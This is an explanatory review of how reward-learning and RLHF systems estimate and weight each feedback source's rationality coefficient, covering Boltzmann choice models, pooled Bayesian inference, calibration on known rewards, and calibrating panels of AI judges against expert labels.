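# Estimating how rational and reliable each source is when combining reward feedback

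## How noisy choices become evidence about a reward

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers its goal from human behaviour instead of being given one in advance. The system estimates a reward function, which assigns each course of action a number that is higher for the ones people want. Roboticists use the method to train robot arms and vehicles, and AI companies use a version called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models on people's judgments of which response is better. The people who supply this evidence make mistakes, some far more than others, so the system also needs to estimate how much to trust each of them.

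Suppose a robot carrying dishes across a room can either drive over a rug in the middle or take the longer way round it. One person watches recordings of both routes on three occasions and, after thinking about it, picks the long way each time. Another person, in a hurry and using an awkward joystick, drives the robot across the room 40 times, going round the rug 17 times and over it 23 times. Counting every choice equally favours the rug, 23 to 20. Most people would want to give the joystick runs less weight, but it is hard to say how much less.

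Real experiments produce the same mixture. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) asked seven people for both comparisons and demonstrations in a grid of coloured tiles, and deliberately made the demonstrations hard by using controls that tended to slip. In *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) had fifteen people steer a robot arm from a keyboard. Many of them struggled, and one wrote, "I had a hard time controlling the robot".

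### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how to put joystick runs, verdicts on recordings and many other kinds of feedback into one form. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, made by a person who tends to pick options with higher reward. To use a new kind of feedback, a designer has to specify the options the person had and the robot behaviour that each option stands for, which Jeon and colleagues call that option's grounding. Behaviour here means a trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions, because that is what the reward function scores.

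| Feedback | What the person chooses among | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have produced | The trajectory itself |
| Stop command | Pressing the button, or leaving it alone | The trajectory so far followed by standing still, or the whole planned trajectory |
| Reward or punishment | A plus or a minus | What the robot did, or what the person had expected it to do |

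The stop command shows why the grounding is needed, since a button press has no reward of its own. Someone who presses the button could have left it alone, so the press amounts to a preference for a robot that stands still over one that carries on. The learner can use this comparison between two trajectories like any other.

Both options in a comparison are on the screen, but the learner has to guess what the options were in a demonstration. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can lead to a wrong inference. If the person with the joystick never realised that the robot could fit between the rug and the wall, the 23 runs over the rug are no evidence that driving over it is fine.

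### The rationality coefficient

The form of the tendency to pick better options is the same throughout. If r is the reward function and c is the option chosen, then

P(c | r) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ that was available, and r(c) is the reward of the trajectory that c stands for. A person who chooses this way is Boltzmann-rational. The number β is the rationality coefficient. At β = 0 all options are equally likely and the choice carries no information. As β grows, the best option takes nearly all the probability.

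With two options the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B)))).

The two rewards affect the chance of a correct answer only through their difference, the reward gap. The table gives this chance for three values of β.

| Reward gap | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
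| 0.5 | 51% | 62% | 82% |
| 1 | 52% | 73% | 95% |
| 3 | 57% | 95% | 99.99% |

A Boltzmann-rational person makes mistakes mostly when the options have similar rewards. This is often realistic. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that asks whether its owner would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour, which no human can answer reliably. Another measure of reliability, the correctness probability η, gives a source the same chance of reporting the true preference regardless of the reward gap. The table shows 95% twice because β = 3 with a gap of 1 predicts the same answers as β = 1 with a gap of 3, so a learner given neither number can confuse the two cases.

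Work on language models mostly uses the Bradley–Terry model without β, which is equivalent to setting β = 1. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) use this form in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and point out that comparisons can reveal only differences in reward, since adding 10 to the reward of every response leaves the predicted answers unchanged.

For demonstrations, Jeon and colleagues keep the general formula and let the sum run over all possible trajectories. This is simple to write and awful to compute. *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) objects that the set of options may be infinite. There is also a conceptual problem, which Ghosal and colleagues raise: where the controls slip, nobody can select a whole trajectory in advance. They therefore treat a demonstration as a string of smaller choices, one action at a time:

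P(demonstration | r) = Π exp(β · Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q(s, b)).

The product runs over the steps of the demonstration. At each step, the person takes action a in state s. The sum covers every action b available in that state, and Q is the expected total reward from taking an action and then continuing sensibly.

How often a person with a given β picks the best option depends on how many options there are. Suppose the best option's reward is 1 higher than that of every other option, and β = 1. The person picks the best option 73% of the time when there are two options, but only 2.7% of the time when there are a hundred. With a hundred options, raising β to 3 increases this to only 17%. A demonstrator who rarely produces the best trajectory may therefore be no less rational, as measured by β, than someone who gets most comparisons right.

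Researchers currently use at least three likelihoods for stop commands. In the version of Jeon and colleagues, the person chooses between two options, so the Bradley–Terry form applies. If carrying on would be worse than standing still by 2, a person with β = 1 presses the button 88% of the time. Ghosal and colleagues let the person see the whole planned trajectory and choose when to cut it off, so the sum runs over all possible stopping times. The most recent version comes from Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, a method for learning from several feedback types at once. It replaces the choice among options with a chance of stopping at each moment, 1 − exp(−λ × accumulated shortfall), where the shortfall is the reward that the robot's actions have lost so far, with older mistakes counting for less. The parameter λ measures how unforgiving the supervisor is and takes the place of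 β. A coefficient estimated under one of these models is of little use in another, even for the same person and button. Stops may also contribute little by themselves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classes them as a supplement to other feedback because they are infrequent and carry little information.

### Adding up the evidence

Each of these formulas gives the probability of an answer if the reward function were r. Bayes' rule turns that round. The learner starts with a prior, a probability for each candidate reward function, and multiplies it by the likelihood of every answer it has received from any source:

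P(r | all answers) ∝ P(r) × Π P(cᵢ | r, β̂ᵢ).

This is the pooled posterior. A source can be a feedback type, a person or an AI judge. The hat on β̂ marks it as the learner's assumed coefficient for the source of answer i, which may differ from the true one. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, in which each answer contributes

β̂ᵢ · r(cᵢ) − log Σ exp(β̂ᵢ · r(c′)).

In the rug example, suppose the learner considers only two reward functions and initially considers them equally likely. The long way's reward is 1 higher than the rug route's under the first function and 1 lower under the second. The room has only two routes, so a joystick run is a choice between two options, just like a verdict on the recordings. Choosing the long way in either case is exp(β̂) times as probable under the first reward function as under the second, so it shifts the log-odds by β̂ toward the first.

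If β̂ is 3 for the careful person and 0.1 for the hurried one, the careful person's three verdicts add 9 to the log-odds for the long way. The hurried person's joystick runs went over the rug six more times than round it, which subtracts 0.6. The total is 8.4, or odds of about 4,400 to 1 for the long way. At these values, one careful answer counts for as much as thirty hurried ones. If β̂ is 1 for both people, the total is 3 − 6 = −3, or odds of about 20 to 1 for the rug, because all choices now count equally and the noisier source supplied more of them.

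Engineers who combine feedback without likelihoods have to choose these exchange rates by hand. Baur and colleagues describe a learner with one demonstration and 25 comparisons. If it adds up a separate training loss for each type of feedback, the relative weights are in general arbitrary. Likelihoods remove that choice only once the noise parameters have values, so much of the weighting problem becomes the problem of determining β̂. Baur and colleagues leave open whether the designer sets these values or the system infers them.

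The multiplication also assumes that answers are independent once the reward is fixed. Two people who confer before answering violate this assumption and, less obviously, so does one person with several ways to respond. Jeon and colleagues observe that someone who hits the stop button when they could have nudged the robot's arm reveals something about the reward by that choice, and the simple product leaves out that information.

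Bıyık and colleagues built a pooled learner of this kind. They set β̂ to 0.02 for demonstrations and left the coefficient out for comparisons, which makes it 1, so the same difference in reward counted one-fiftieth as much in a demonstration as in a comparison. One demonstration before the comparisons sped up learning in all three of their simulated tasks. Three demonstrations worked better than one in a lunar-landing game and, for a while, in a driving task. On the robot arm, three worked worse than one but better than none. They explain that good demonstrations are hard to produce on the arm, and that several poor ones pulled the estimate away from the true reward. Purely random errors should cancel out as demonstrations are added, so these errors seem more likely to be biased in the same direction. A shortcut in their update may also have contributed. For demonstrations, it keeps the first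 of the two terms above but drops the second, a sum over alternatives that is hard to compute and also depends on the reward.

When β̂ is infinite, an answer rules out every reward function under which some other option would have been better, so there are no odds to calculate. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this limit to reduce demonstrations, comparisons, stops and corrections to linear inequalities on the reward. This makes the geometry simple, but a single mistaken answer can permanently eliminate the true reward.

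### Why this formula

People do not compute exponentials when they choose, so the Boltzmann form needs a justification. The supplement to the paper by Jeon and colleagues gives one based on Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, in which people with limited time and attention settle for an option that is good enough. Suppose that a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by ε on average. Many patterns of choice have that average. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most random of them, which assumes nothing beyond the average itself. The solution is exactly the Boltzmann formula, with a single value of β for each ε.

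A larger ε means a smaller β, and β goes to infinity as ε shrinks to zero. β is 0 when ε equals the shortfall of someone who picks at random, and it is negative for anyone who does worse than random. With two options and a reward gap of 1, the average shortfall ε is the probability of picking the worse option, so β = ln((1 − ε) / ε). An ε of 0.27 gives a β of about 1, and an ε of 0.05 gives about 2.9.

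*Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) draws on another justification, from Ortega and Braun. In their account, a person starts out indifferent between the options and makes an effort to discover which are good, and β represents how much effort the person can put in.

The satisficing argument supports the shape of the formula for one set of options. It gives less support to using the same β across questions, because someone with a constant tolerance for loss would have a β that changes with the gap between the options. For example, if the tolerated loss stays at 0.27 but the gap between two options widens from 1 to 10, β falls from 1 to about 0.36.

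### Four views on setting the coefficients

The most common practice is to give every source the same value of β. Ghosal and colleagues report that earlier work mostly left β at 1 or fixed it by rule of thumb, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the same practice in RLHF. Ghosal and colleagues argue instead for calibration, in which each source first answers questions about a reward the learner already knows, so that its error rate can be measured. Joint estimation needs no known answers and infers the reward and every source's reliability together, largely from how well the sources agree. Others doubt that disagreement is noise, either because cognitive biases push many people's answers the same way, as Horter and colleagues stress, or because annotators may have the authority to decide what a system should do.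 *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes this authority from annotators' role as witnesses to some fact.

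## The view that one rationality coefficient serves for every source

There is a good argument for giving every source the same β̂. In the choice model, β appears only multiplied by the reward. Suppose three routes are worth 0, 1 and 2 to a person whose true β is 3. A learner that assumes β̂ = 1 will overestimate every reward gap threefold, valuing the routes at 0, 3 and 6. The best route is still the best, and it compares with a gamble between the other two as before. The error does no harm if the reward function is used only to choose behaviour.

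### What the theorems cover

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) proved a version of this for demonstrations. Their learner has unlimited data on how one person acts and picks a reward function that reproduces this behaviour exactly under its model of the person. They count a mistake in the model as harmless if the learned reward still ranks all policies (rules for choosing an action in each state) in the true order. If the learner models the person as Boltzmann-rational, the only harmless mistake is a wrong β, and it is harmless however wrong β is.

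The learner reproduces the person's action probabilities only if β̂ times its difference in Q between any two actions equals β times the true difference. The learned reward is therefore β/β̂ times the true reward, apart from adjustments that never affect which policy is better. Multiplying a reward by a positive number does not change how it ranks policies.

The other half of the theorem also supports the defence, because it suggests that designers should worry about the discount factor instead of β. The discount factor sets how much a person cares about later rewards relative to immediate ones. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) shows that the Boltzmann model tolerates any error in β but none in the discount factor. Treating people as infallible (β̂ = ∞) is also worse than picking an arbitrary finite number, since Skalse and Abate show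 that a learner which assumes optimal choices has no protection against any mistake in its model.

They also consider a weaker test, which requires only that the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true one. The Boltzmann model passes whenever, in each state, the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often, even if their β varies from state to state. It should also pass for a pool of demonstrators who share a reward but have different values of β, since the best action is the most common one for each of them and therefore for the pool. However, the learner needs a reward function flexible enough to reproduce the pooled behaviour exactly and enough data to know that behaviour in every state, and real robots rarely have either.

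In language models, the scale of the reward matters only slightly. Developers usually train the model to maximise reward minus τ times a penalty for drifting from the original model. Liu and colleagues show that the best policy then gives each response a probability proportional to its probability under the original model times exp(reward / τ). Tripling all the rewards therefore has the same effect as dividing τ by three, so an engineer who tunes τ by trial and error will correct for a wrong β̂ without knowing it.

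### The price of more parameters

Replacing the constant with a coefficient for each source means estimating all of them, which takes a lot of data. Suppose an annotator with β = 1 answers questions whose reward gap is known to be 1. Each answer gives 0.73 × 0.27 ≈ 0.2 units of information about β, so the standard error is about 0.5 after 20 answers and 0.23 after 100. With 20 answers each, two equally reliable people could easily end up with estimates of 0.7 and 1.4, and the learner would count one of them twice as heavily as the other. In practice the gaps are unknown, which makes β harder to estimate.

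Richer models of behaviour are harder still to learn. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that Shah and colleagues ran into significant practical difficulties when they tried to learn the whole behavioural model from data. Skalse and Abate also think that no realistic model of human choice will ever be free of error. If so, it makes sense to prefer a model whose most likely error is harmless.

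Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, measure both the drawbacks and the benefits of modelling differences between people, though their annotators differ in their preferences rather than in how reliably they choose. They relabelled a dataset of chatbot responses using three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. A reward model that ignored the types agreed with the users' average reward on 89.6% of test cases, compared with 93.9% for one trained on labels from all three types.

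To get those labels, they resampled the three types' answers to each pair until all three agreed. They also proved that, with more than three types, a method that trains the language model directly on such data can be guaranteed to converge on the right policy only if it discards every case in which the types disagree. If four types each pick the better response 70% of the time, this throws away three quarters of the data. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids this loss but takes more computation. A gain of four percentage points may not justify either the lost data or the extra computation, and the gain could be smaller still in a crowd that is already careful.

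### Pooled annotators in language-model training

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) reports that almost all deployed systems treat their feedback as coming from a single teacher with fixed noise, although it comes from a large and varied group. It cites three influential projects: OpenAI's work on summarisation, OpenAI's InstructGPT model, and Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant. According to the paper, all three made this assumption even though annotators and researchers disagreed with each other between 23% and 37% of the time.

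Even the single-teacher model predicts roughly this much disagreement. If two people each give the better answer with probability p, independently, they disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). A p of 87% gives 23% disagreement, and a p of 76% gives 37%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people with β = 1 would be this accurate on questions where the two answers' rewards differ by about 1.9 and 1.1, respectively.

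If half the annotators in a pool are right 95% of the time and half are right 60% of the time, they would disagree on 35% of questions, the same rate as in a pool where everyone is right 77.5% of the time. A developer therefore cannot tell from the overall disagreement rate whether one coefficient is enough, and has to keep track of who gave which answer. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring real differences between annotators can bias the estimated reward.

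### Six feedback types treated alike

The sources in language-model training all answer the same kind of question. By contrast, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, tested six kinds of feedback on ten simulated tasks, including robot walking and motorway driving. All of the feedback came from software with access to the true reward or to well-trained agents.

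| Feedback type | What the simulated person provides |
|---|---|
| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for a stretch of behaviour |
| Comparison | The better of two stretches |
| Demonstration | An expert's behaviour, which the learner ranks above random behaviour |
| Correction | An expert's improvement on a particular stretch |
| Description | The average reward of a cluster of similar situations and actions |
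| Descriptive preference | The better of two such clusters |

In the main experiments, all six sources were error-free, which Metz and colleagues describe as β = ∞. They trained a separate reward model on each type of feedback and then an agent on each reward model. Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally did best, although demonstrations did best on a swimming task. Other types of feedback often matched or beat comparisons, the standard choice for language models.

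One method of combining the six reward models took a plain average of their predictions, and the other gave more weight to models that were less uncertain. On a running task called HalfCheetah, the combination did as well as the best single feedback type. On a walking task, it did no better than the average single type, and sometimes worse. In preliminary trials with a simpler set-up, results improved considerably when corrections, the weakest type there, were left out. Weighting by uncertainty is a poor substitute for knowing which source to trust, because a model trained on consistently misleading feedback can make wrong predictions with low uncertainty.

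Scale was also a problem in the preliminary trials, which averaged the reward models of two to four feedback types at a time. The models' outputs differed in scale, so the researchers had to normalise them first. Each model's scale was arbitrary on its own, but it determined how much that source counted when the models were added together.

Metz and colleagues added noise to all six types of feedback, in amounts they intended to be comparable. As noise increased, the learned rewards correlated less with the true reward, and the drop was larger for ratings and comparisons than for descriptions. Rewards learned from demonstrations had a lower correlation to begin with and changed less. If comparable noise affects the six types this differently, a single rationality coefficient is unlikely to describe them all.

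However, the agents trained on these rewards often still performed surprisingly well, and moderate noise sometimes improved their performance, particularly with corrections. The researchers suggest that noise may keep a model from overfitting to pairs that are nearly equal. They also found only a weak link between how closely a learned reward matched the true one and how well the agent performed, which is somewhat reassuring for a designer with a crude β̂. But the noise was artificial, and the study did not test whether a separate coefficient for each feedback type would have helped.

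### Why one Boltzmann model cannot stand for several

The main objection to using one rationality coefficient for every source is that some mixtures of Bradley–Terry choosers do not fit any single Bradley–Terry model, whatever rewards it assigns. In a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring C to A must equal the log-odds of preferring B to A plus those of preferring C to B. Shirali and colleagues use an equivalent condition to prove that some mixtures do not fit.

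Freedman and colleagues give an example of two people who value three options at (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4). When their choices are averaged, the log-odds are 1.00 for the second option over the first and 1.42 for the third over the second. Under a single Boltzmann model, the log-odds for the third over the first should be the sum, 2.42, but they are 2.40. This violation is real but tiny, changing the predicted answers by about 0.2 percentage points. Freedman and colleagues describe the result as a proof that a single Boltzmann model cannot represent a mixture, but the theorem establishes only that such mixtures exist, not how much they matter.

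The example also involves two different rewards, whereas the default is usually about people who share a reward and differ in β. The same argument applies to them, and the violation can be much larger. Suppose the options are worth 0, 1 and 2, and the pool is half careful people with β = 3 and half hurried people with β = 0.1. The table shows how often the pool picks the better option, and what a single Bradley–Terry model predicts when fitted to unlimited data.

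| Reward gap | The pool's choices | Model fitted to all three pairs | Model fitted to neighbouring pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 69% | 74% |
| 2 | 77% | 83% | 89% |

The hurried half of the pool is close to guessing even when the gap is large, so the pool's accuracy levels off in a way that no single β can reproduce. The last two columns differ because the fit is a compromise. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when the model is wrong, fitting it minimises the average KL divergence between the actual and predicted choices, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. Changing which pairs people compare therefore changes the fit, even with unlimited data.

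### Which parts of the defence fail

When a learner pools feedback from several sources, multiplying every source's β̂ by the same number just divides the inferred reward by that number, so only the ratios between coefficients matter. Setting β̂ = 1 for every source assumes that all these ratios are 1, which can distort the inferred reward if they are not.

Suppose routes A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Only hurried people compare A with C, and they prefer A 55% of the time. Only careful people compare B with C, and they prefer B 95% of the time. If the learner assumes β̂ = 1 for both groups, it estimates that A beats C by 0.2 and B beats C by 3, so it wrongly ranks B above A. More data from the same people will only increase its confidence in this ranking.

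The mistake depends on the two groups answering different questions. The default does better if everyone draws questions at random from the same pool. Shirali and colleagues, adapting an earlier result, show that with enough data a single fit ranks options by how often they win against the alternatives in the dataset. When people share a reward, a better option wins more often against any given alternative, whatever the mixture of careful and hurried people, so the ranking is correct. The relative sizes of the gaps between the estimated rewards may still be wrong, which matters when a system must weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss.

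A company that assigns prompts to its annotators at random comes fairly close to meeting this condition, but a robot that combines demonstrations with comparisons does not, because the two types of feedback are inherently answers to different questions. The case for a single coefficient is therefore much weaker across feedback types than across annotators doing the same task.

Random assignment does not help if people want different things. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, two equally large groups value three responses at (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4). The second response has the highest average reward. A single fit to everyone's comparisons ranks the first response on top if everyone has β = 1, but the second response on top if everyone has β = 0.5. For a single person, changing β would not alter the ranking. Shirali and colleagues also estimated rewards for different political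 groups from 1,519 questions in Pew opinion surveys. They found that changing how often each answer appeared in the comparisons could change the pooled ranking for 306 of the questions.

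## The view that each source should be calibrated on a known reward

If the ratios between coefficients matter, the designer needs a way to find them. Calibration measures them directly by testing each source on a known reward, so the designer learns only about the person from any mistake.

### From a test score to a coefficient

The designer starts by choosing a known reward r′ and explaining it, for example 2 points for each blue tile and −1 for each red one. The person then answers questions or gives demonstrations as if they wanted those points. Finally, the designer looks for the coefficient that makes these choices most likely:

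β̂ = the β that maximises Σ [β · r′(cᵢ) − log Σ exp(β · r′(c′))].

The outer sum runs over the person's answers and the inner one over the options for each answer. The terms are the same as in the pooled posterior, but the learner now fixes the reward and searches for β instead of fixing β̂ and searching for the reward. The solution is the β at which the average reward the model predicts equals the average reward the person's choices earned.

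Suppose a person answers 20 comparisons, each with a reward gap of 1, and gets 16 right. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 80% accuracy when β = ln(0.8 / 0.2) = ln 4, or about 1.39. The standard error of this estimate is 1 / √(20 × 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 0.56, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 2.5. The right weight for this person's answers could therefore be anywhere from about a fifth of the estimated weight to nearly twice the estimated weight.

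Better questions narrow the interval slightly. We learn little about β from options so close in reward that everyone guesses, or so far apart that everyone is right. The most informative gap in reward is about 2.4 / β, where the person is right 92% of the time. Even if all 20 comparisons have that gap, the standard error is still about a third of β.

A perfect score causes a different problem, because it makes the estimate of β infinite. Every increase in β makes 20 correct answers out of 20 more likely, so the estimate implies that the person will never make a mistake. Yet someone with a β of only 1.6 would get a perfect score one time in 40. A prior on the person's reliability fixes this. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026), a study of panels of AI judges, uses a simple prior that adds one right answer and one wrong answer to each judge's record.

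| Correct out of 20, gap of 1 | β̂ without a prior | β̂ with one extra right and one extra wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.39 | 1.22 |
| 19 | 2.94 | 2.30 |
| 20 | infinite | 3.04 |

### Coloured grids and seven people

The main evidence for calibrating several feedback types comes from Ghosal and colleagues. They used 10-by-10 grids in which each tile has one of four colours and the reward depends on the colours the agent steps on. They first tested simulated people who were exactly Boltzmann-rational. Each gave five answers for each of four randomly chosen calibration rewards. The learner fitted β̂ to these 20 answers, then inferred a new reward from five more. It did about as well as a learner that knew the true β and, when the simulated person was very noisy, much better than one that assumed β̂ = 1.

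The mean error in the fitted coefficient was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for stops. These errors are far smaller than the interval in the example above. If 20 comparisons leave a standard error of at least a third of β, a typical error of 0.06 is likely only when β is around 0.2, so a designer should not expect the same precision for a careful person whose β is above 1.

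The same paper's user study had seven participants, aged 21 to 58. Each gave 25 demonstrations and then 25 comparisons, in blocks of five, with a new reward for each block. The screen always showed how many points each colour was worth. For demonstrations, participants steered the agent with the arrow keys at six steps per second, and it kept moving in its last direction if they pressed nothing. For comparisons, they had no time limit and could see both routes and a count of the steps spent on each colour.

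Ghosal and colleagues held out each of the five rewards in turn. They fitted β̂ to a person's answers about the other four, then used it to infer the held-out reward from that person's answers about it. This gave five trials per person, or 35 in all. They measured regret on a scale where 0 means optimal behaviour and 1 means no better than random, and used a paired t-test to compare regret under the fitted β̂ with regret under the default of 1.

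Fitting significantly reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02). The difference was not significant for comparisons (p = 0.34), which makes sense because people answered them almost perfectly, leaving little noise to model. The clearest benefit came when the learner could choose which type of feedback to use next (p = 0.0001).

These p-values are probably too small, because they treat the 35 trials as independent. Each person contributes five trials, and any two of those share three of their four calibration rewards. In the worst case, where a person's five trials all show the same difference, there are effectively only seven observations, and the p-value of 0.0001 rises to about 0.1. The correct value is probably somewhere between the two. The result for demonstrations alone is more fragile, since its p-value is already 0.02 when the trials are treated as independent.

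The study also gave calibration extra answers that it didn't count in the comparison. The learner used 20 answers to fit β̂ for a feedback type and only five to infer the reward. A designer who can collect 25 answers could instead use all of them on the real task and keep β̂ = 1, but the study did not compare calibration with this alternative. Calibration is more worthwhile when the same person will go on to answer hundreds of questions, provided that the coefficient stays the same.

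### Getting the reward into someone's head

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that the method's main limitation is its assumption that an experimenter can "incept" a reward into a person's head. They chose the method for simplicity, not practicality. They cite a driving simulator where this kind of calibration worked well, but expect it to be difficult elsewhere. It is much harder to tell someone exactly how much to value tact in a chatbot's reply, and then have them judge replies as if they held that value, than to tell them that blue tiles are worth 2 points.

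People need some teaching to understand even simple rewards. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), the experimenters taught people the rules and rewards of a delivery game, asked each for 40 to 50 preferences and then tested their understanding. They removed the data of those who scored poorly, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. This filter is sensible for studying how people choose, but in a calibration session it would remove many of the least reliable people and make the estimate of β too high for the whole group.

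The experiment also suggests that the formula may be wrong even when the reward is known. People's answers seemed to depend less on the points collected in each clip than on how far the behaviour fell short of the best available. If β̂ were fitted to points alone, this consistent way of answering would look like noise.

Teaching may change what the designer is trying to measure. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants learn a particular statistic for comparing clips, see a worked example and practise with feedback before they label anything. The hypothesis is that this training will make their answers fit the intended model more closely. If it does, a β̂ measured after careful instruction describes instructed people, and ordinary annotators, who never see a true reward function, may be noisier.

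### Gold questions

As a cheaper substitute, companies that buy labels from crowdworkers mix in gold questions, which experts have already answered, and score each worker on them. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, call this the default approach on many platforms. They object that gold questions often don't exist for a task, and that paying people to answer questions with known answers is costly and inefficient. Some methods meant to work without known answers still need a few. For example, Crowd-BT, a 2013 model that estimates rewards and workers' reliability together, uses gold questions to set its starting values.

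For a gold question, we know which option is better but usually not by how much. A source's answers to gold questions therefore let us estimate η, its probability of answering similar questions correctly, but we have to guess the reward gap to convert η into β.

Experts agree most easily on questions with obvious answers, so a designer who treats such gold questions as typical will overrate every worker. If all workers answer the same gold questions, the ratios between their estimated rationality are still correct under the Boltzmann model, and a pooled learner needs only those ratios. The overestimate becomes a problem when the designer compares workers who answered different gold questions, or compares labels with demonstrations.

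### Estimating β from one repeated comparison

Freedman and colleagues turn this observation into a procedure. Take two items and ask a teacher, their word for a source, to compare them many times. If the teacher picks the worse item with probability P, then

ln(1/P − 1) = β × reward gap.

A teacher who is wrong 20% of the time scores ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and one who is wrong 40% of the time scores ln 1.5 ≈ 0.41. The designer doesn't know the gap, but it is the same for both teachers, so the first teacher's β is about 3.4 times the second's. If the designer also knew the gap, they could calculate each β. Estimating the ratio requires only one pair of items where the designer knows which is better, not a full known reward.

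They tested the procedure in simulation on two teachers with β of 0.01 and 1. After 1,000 steps of random actions, they estimated both β values and rescaled them so that the larger was 1. The mean squared error over 100 simulations was 0.061, which they call accurate. Its square root is about 0.25, which is small next to 1 but 25 times the noisy teacher's true β. The procedure can tell a good teacher from a useless one, but these results don't show that it can accurately estimate a very noisy teacher's β.

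Repeating a question also works less well with people, because they remember their earlier answers. It suits instruments better, and the teachers in the paper's worked case are three COVID-19 tests. Published sensitivities give β values of 0.36 for a symptom survey, 1.32 for an antigen test and 2.54 for a PCR test. At a reward gap of 1, these correspond to accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93%. But the utilities run from 0.5 for a patient with fever to 8 for one with no symptoms, and at that largest gap of 7.5 even the survey would be right 94% of the time.

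### Calibrating AI judges against expert labels

Calibration has become most practical for AI judges, which are language models that grade the output of other models. A judge can answer thousands of questions cheaply, nobody has to teach it a reward, and a small set of expert labels supplies the known answers. Most work on calibrating judges measures error rates instead of β.

A judge that marks answers as correct or incorrect can fail in two ways. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate both from answers that humans have also marked. Sensitivity is the chance that the judge passes a correct answer, and specificity is the chance that it fails an incorrect one. The correctness probability η is the special case where the two are equal. If the judge passes a share p of all answers, the corrected estimate of the share that is really correct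 is

(p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 passes 60% of answers, the estimated share of correct answers is 50%. This estimate depends on both rates, so errors in either rate affect it. In one of the paper's examples with these rates, it takes about 200 human labels to get a 95% interval narrower than 0.1, even with an unlimited supply of judged answers.

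The problem of weighting also arises with panels of judges. Li weighted 38 judges by their scores on labelled pairs from JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct answers. The weighted vote was right 73.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% for a simple majority, but its probabilities were much worse. On log loss, which penalises confident mistakes, it scored 1.22 against 0.57 for the majority, and always answering "50%" would have scored 0.69. This is probably because the weights treat the judges as independent, although they come from only nine model families. Even if each source is measured correctly, the pooled estimate can still be wrong when the sources tend to make the same mistakes.

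Li's solution is to refit the pooled probability to the labels. After refitting, keeping all the judges usually beat keeping only the most accurate few, and the log loss on JudgeBench fell to 0.016. That loss is suspiciously low, since it corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 98%, and it's hard to see how rescaling a vote that is right 74% of the time could achieve this. One possible explanation is that the correct label was nearly always the same one and the refit learned to predict it. The advice to keep weak judges needs a test that rules this out.

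Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, use AI judges to reduce the number of human labels needed. They collected more than 410,000 verdicts from 21 judges, removed each judge's tendency to favour the answer shown first, and extracted the scores on which the judges broadly agreed. They then fitted the human comparisons to these scores. The simplest version fits one number, which measures how strongly human choices follow the judges' consensus. This number plays the same role as β, with the consensus in place of the known reward.

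Without the judges, ranking the 20 chatbots in their data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, requires estimating 19 numbers. The human-only fit needed 800 comparisons to give finite estimates in every trial, which is a larger version of the problem with perfect scores. Adding the judges gave good rankings from far fewer human comparisons. However, one number cannot correct the judges' consensus when it differs from what people want, so another version of the method also lets the human answers revise the consensus.

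Adding more judges is not always worthwhile. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) points out that each one uses up some of the labels available for calibration. It also finds that simple reliability weights often capture most of the useful signal on current benchmarks, which is encouraging for a method as crude as using one coefficient per source.

### Whether the coefficient carries over

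A calibrated coefficient is useful only if it still holds when the reward is unknown. Ghosal and colleagues partly tested this, because their held-out reward was new. But the grid, controls and person were the same, and the new reward was still shown on the screen. In their simulations, the best-fitting β was stable across rewards for short-sighted people but varied for over-optimistic ones.

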